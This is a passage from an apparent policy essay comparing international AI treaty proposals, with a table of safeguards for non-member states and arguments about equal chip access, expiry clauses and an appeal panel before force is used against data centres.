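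The argument is weakest when used to justify force. India, Pakistan and Russia have nuclear weapons, and a treaty member that bombed a data centre in one of them could itself cause a catastrophe. In practice, members would mainly threaten weaker states, which are also the states that have mainly been labelled outlaws.

### Safeguards for states outside

States left out of drafting a treaty could accept their exclusion more easily if they knew what the treaty required of them and could challenge mistakes. The proposals differ considerably in how far they allow this.

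| Safeguard | Country certification | Secure Chips Agreement | Superintelligence treaty | G20-based forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published entry criteria | Minimum standards for certification | Compliance with the agency's safeguards | None for a Council seat | G20 membership, or a company or model above a computing threshold |
| Right to be heard | All UN members can comment on the design | None set out for buyers | Members only | Members, with academics and civil society as advisers |
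| Equal treatment for compliant non-members | Yes, and countries can choose their own methods | Yes, for chip sales | Only a suggestion for Taiwan | None set out |
| Review dates | Regular revision, but no fixed dates | Reassessment once a state complies | A conference every three years | None set out |
| Appeal | None set out | None set out | Members can complain to the Council | None set out |

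The easiest safeguard to add to the superintelligence treaty would be equal treatment for non-members that follow its rules, which the ozone treaty provides through an exemption for compliant non-parties. A state that declared its chips, admitted inspectors and stayed under the training limits would be no more dangerous than a member, so global danger is no reason to deny it chips. Scher and colleagues want access to chips to encourage states to join. Members must also give a year's notice before leaving, but a non-member could promise the same notice in its declaration.

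A review conference every three years offers little protection if two states can ignore its decisions. Making the whole treaty expire unless a large majority renewed it would give the other members real power, but a failed vote could immediately restart the race to superintelligence. It would be safer to limit automatic expiry to the penalties on non-members, such as the restrictions on phone processors, and keep the ban on large training runs in place.

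An appeal matters most where members may use force, because no later ruling can undo a bombing. A small panel, chosen partly by non-members, could hear the evidence about a data centre in private. The usual objection is that this evidence would come from spies and that no government would show it to outsiders. The IAEA faced the same problem in the 1990s, after inspectors had missed secret nuclear sites in Iraq. Trager and colleagues describe how the agency began to use national intelligence while limiting access to a few staff, and how governments could brief its head in private.

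The panel would sometimes have little time to hear a case. Scher and colleagues estimate that a training run at the treaty's limit would take nearly 12 days on 1,000 H100 chips but less than three hours on 100,000. However, a data centre with 100,000 chips takes far longer than that to build and is visible by satellite, so the panel could hear the case before anyone switched it on.
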